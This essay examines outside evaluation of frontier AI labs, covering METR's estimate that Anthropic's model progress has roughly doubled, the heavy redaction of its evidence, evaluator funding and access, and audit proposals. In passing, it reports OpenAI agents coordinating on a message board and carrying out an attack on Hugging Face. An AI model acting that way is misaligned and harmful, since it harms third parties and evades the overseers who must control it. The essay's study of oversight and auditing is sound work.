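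Access to the private version of the report was decisive for judging how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. The version Anthropic published in August acknowledged that the speed-up was considerable, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

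The public sentence was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it was unhelpful because readers could reasonably have imagined a factor of 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A court would probably not call the sentence false, and only someone with both versions of the report could have found the problem.

The second November publication, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports METR's own investigation of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, not just a check of what the company had written. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that METR used about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October and drew on around fifteen interviews and internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. That comes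 to roughly 140 person-days. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI had six days there, or at most 18 person-days on site.

METR's main estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's internal version of a public capabilities index, scores since October 2025 have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models in the analysis, it got 1.4 times. The figure is lower either because Anthropic's older models were better than their scores suggested or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

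METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The estimates depend on several models that Anthropic had not released, so an outsider who looked only at public models could easily have missed the acceleration.

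The result matters for Anthropic's commitments because its duties to delay and to commission an outside review of a heavily redacted report apply only to models that could compress about two years of progress into one. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own reading, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold of "dramatic acceleration", as quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. This isn't certain, because Anthropic's policy uses the pace of 2018 to 2024 as its baseline, while METR used a later period. Anthropic makes the official judgment, and on 5 November it promised to provide its own analysis of where it stands within weeks.

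### A conclusion without most of its evidence

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. For example, METR reported that it saw no sign of significant bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic removed much of the analysis behind this finding.

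Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, defended the decision in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot", he wrote, and he accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that the material is commercially sensitive and that explaining what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster, increasing the danger METR was worried about.

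The second reason is a good one for withholding techniques. If a new way of generating training data had doubled Anthropic's pace, publishing it would be reckless by the company's own reasoning. But the same redactions protect Anthropic from criticism, and an outsider can't tell how much of the missing text was dangerous rather than merely embarrassing. Anthropic was preparing for its stock market listing at the time, which gave it another reason to be careful.

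METR added that much of the redacted evidence allowed several plausible interpretations. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team. That makes a second opinion more valuable, and it wouldn't have to be public. Anthropic could give the same evidence to another evaluator or a government institute and let it say whether it agreed with METR.

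McCandlish says this assessment was separate from the embedded programme. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it, whereas the programme's October terms limit redactions to narrow categories. The embedded team's first report will be an important test of those terms. They are a real improvement if METR can explain, at least in outline, what is driving the speed-up. If most of the important evidence is missing again, the categories are too broad to be called narrow.

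### Who pays and who chooses

METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and free use of their models. It secured about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could keep operating if it lost any one company's goodwill. In 2025, OpenAI said that it offered to pay all its outside assessors, that some declined, and that payment never depended on the results.

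An evaluator paid by the company it evaluates can still be useful, just as accounting firms are paid by the companies they audit. The danger is greater when the evaluator hopes to gain more than its fee. Mowshowitz cites a report by *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused, but few evaluators could ignore the prospect of such a sale while working for the possible buyer.

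Companies' control over who evaluates them is harder to get around than money. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, and OpenAI also approves individual team members in many cases, according to Mother Jones. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators who hold equity in the company, but Anthropic can still prefer evaluators it finds agreeable. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, "explicitly or implicitly", that they have to give something up for privileged access.

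METR itself has given the best evidence for this. OpenAI first offered METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research two days to investigate the Hugging Face attack, then extended the work to six days over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also said the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

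They were honest to admit this, and their worry was legitimate, since a harsher report might have meant no investigation at all after the next attack. Still, even though the evaluator was well funded and unpaid, its report was probably somewhat gentler than it would have been if OpenAI had been required to give it access.

Evaluators also need employees who feel safe talking to them. OpenAI dismissed researchers for allegedly sharing information with METR, and the dismissals are disputed. A company is entitled to act against staff who give trade secrets to outsiders without permission, even well-meaning outsiders, but the case is different if the researchers had raised a safety concern with an evaluator OpenAI had invited. Which description is fairer depends on what they shared, whether they had permission and whether OpenAI offered them another way to raise concerns. Either way, colleagues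 who heard about the dismissals will probably be more careful about what they tell Apollo.

In a public letter in September, evaluators asked for broad access, independent control of their findings, and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have signed the letter. OpenAI could meet part of this request immediately by publishing a rule that it will not punish employees for answering an embedded evaluator's questions truthfully.

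### Voluntary access and formal audits

METR and Apollo can work inside these companies only by invitation. Anthropic could end METR's access after an unwelcome report, and Meta never has to grant access in the first place. A formal audit, by contrast, would have a fixed subject and date, and someone other than the company would decide whether it happens.

OpenAI's assessors are researching models more than they are checking whether the company keeps its promises. Their first assessments cover alignment and safeguards in training and internal use. None of the four has an announced role in checking whether OpenAI follows its Preparedness Framework, whether the Safety and Security Committee learns of incidents in time, or whether the classifiers on the Pentagon's networks enforce the red lines. A compliance review of the kind Homewood and colleagues propose would cover such promises. It would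 need fewer people who understand reinforcement learning and more who know how to test a sample of records.

Other proposals would grade audits by how much assurance they give, much as accountants do. When accountants review a company's accounts, they mostly ask questions and look for oddities, and they give limited assurance. In a full audit they also test the records and controls, and they give more. An AI evaluator who had read documents and interviewed approved staff could report at a low level of assurance, while one who had drawn samples from complete logs could report at a higher one. Readers could then easily see that "we found no subversion" is weaker evidence from the first evaluator than from the second. Anthropic's three tiers grade what an evaluator may see and publish, not how much confidence a finding deserves.

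Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, so a company won't be able to skip the year in which it had an incident, which the Accord doesn't prevent. But the requirement is more than a year away, and incidents can develop much faster than an annual audit cycle. About two months passed between the first note on the OpenAI agents' message board and the attack on Hugging Face. An embedded team with access to the right systems could have noticed the board in May, while an annual auditor would most likely have read about it afterwards.

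An audit that only compares a company with its own framework is easy to pass if the framework is vague, though the auditor could still report that a promise is too vague to test.

California's auditor registry deals with a different weakness, the lack of a common way to tell who is qualified. Today a company can call almost anyone an independent evaluator. A registry could require relevant expertise and disclosure of financial ties, and the state could remove auditors who did careless work. A company could still choose the most lenient auditor on the list. In financial auditing, the PCAOB reduces this problem by inspecting auditors' work and penalising firms that do it badly. A state could go further and assign auditors to companies.

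An auditor would need a security clearance and the Pentagon's consent to get onto a classified network, and neither an annual audit nor a registry would provide these. Even with access, the auditor could publish very little of what the records contained.
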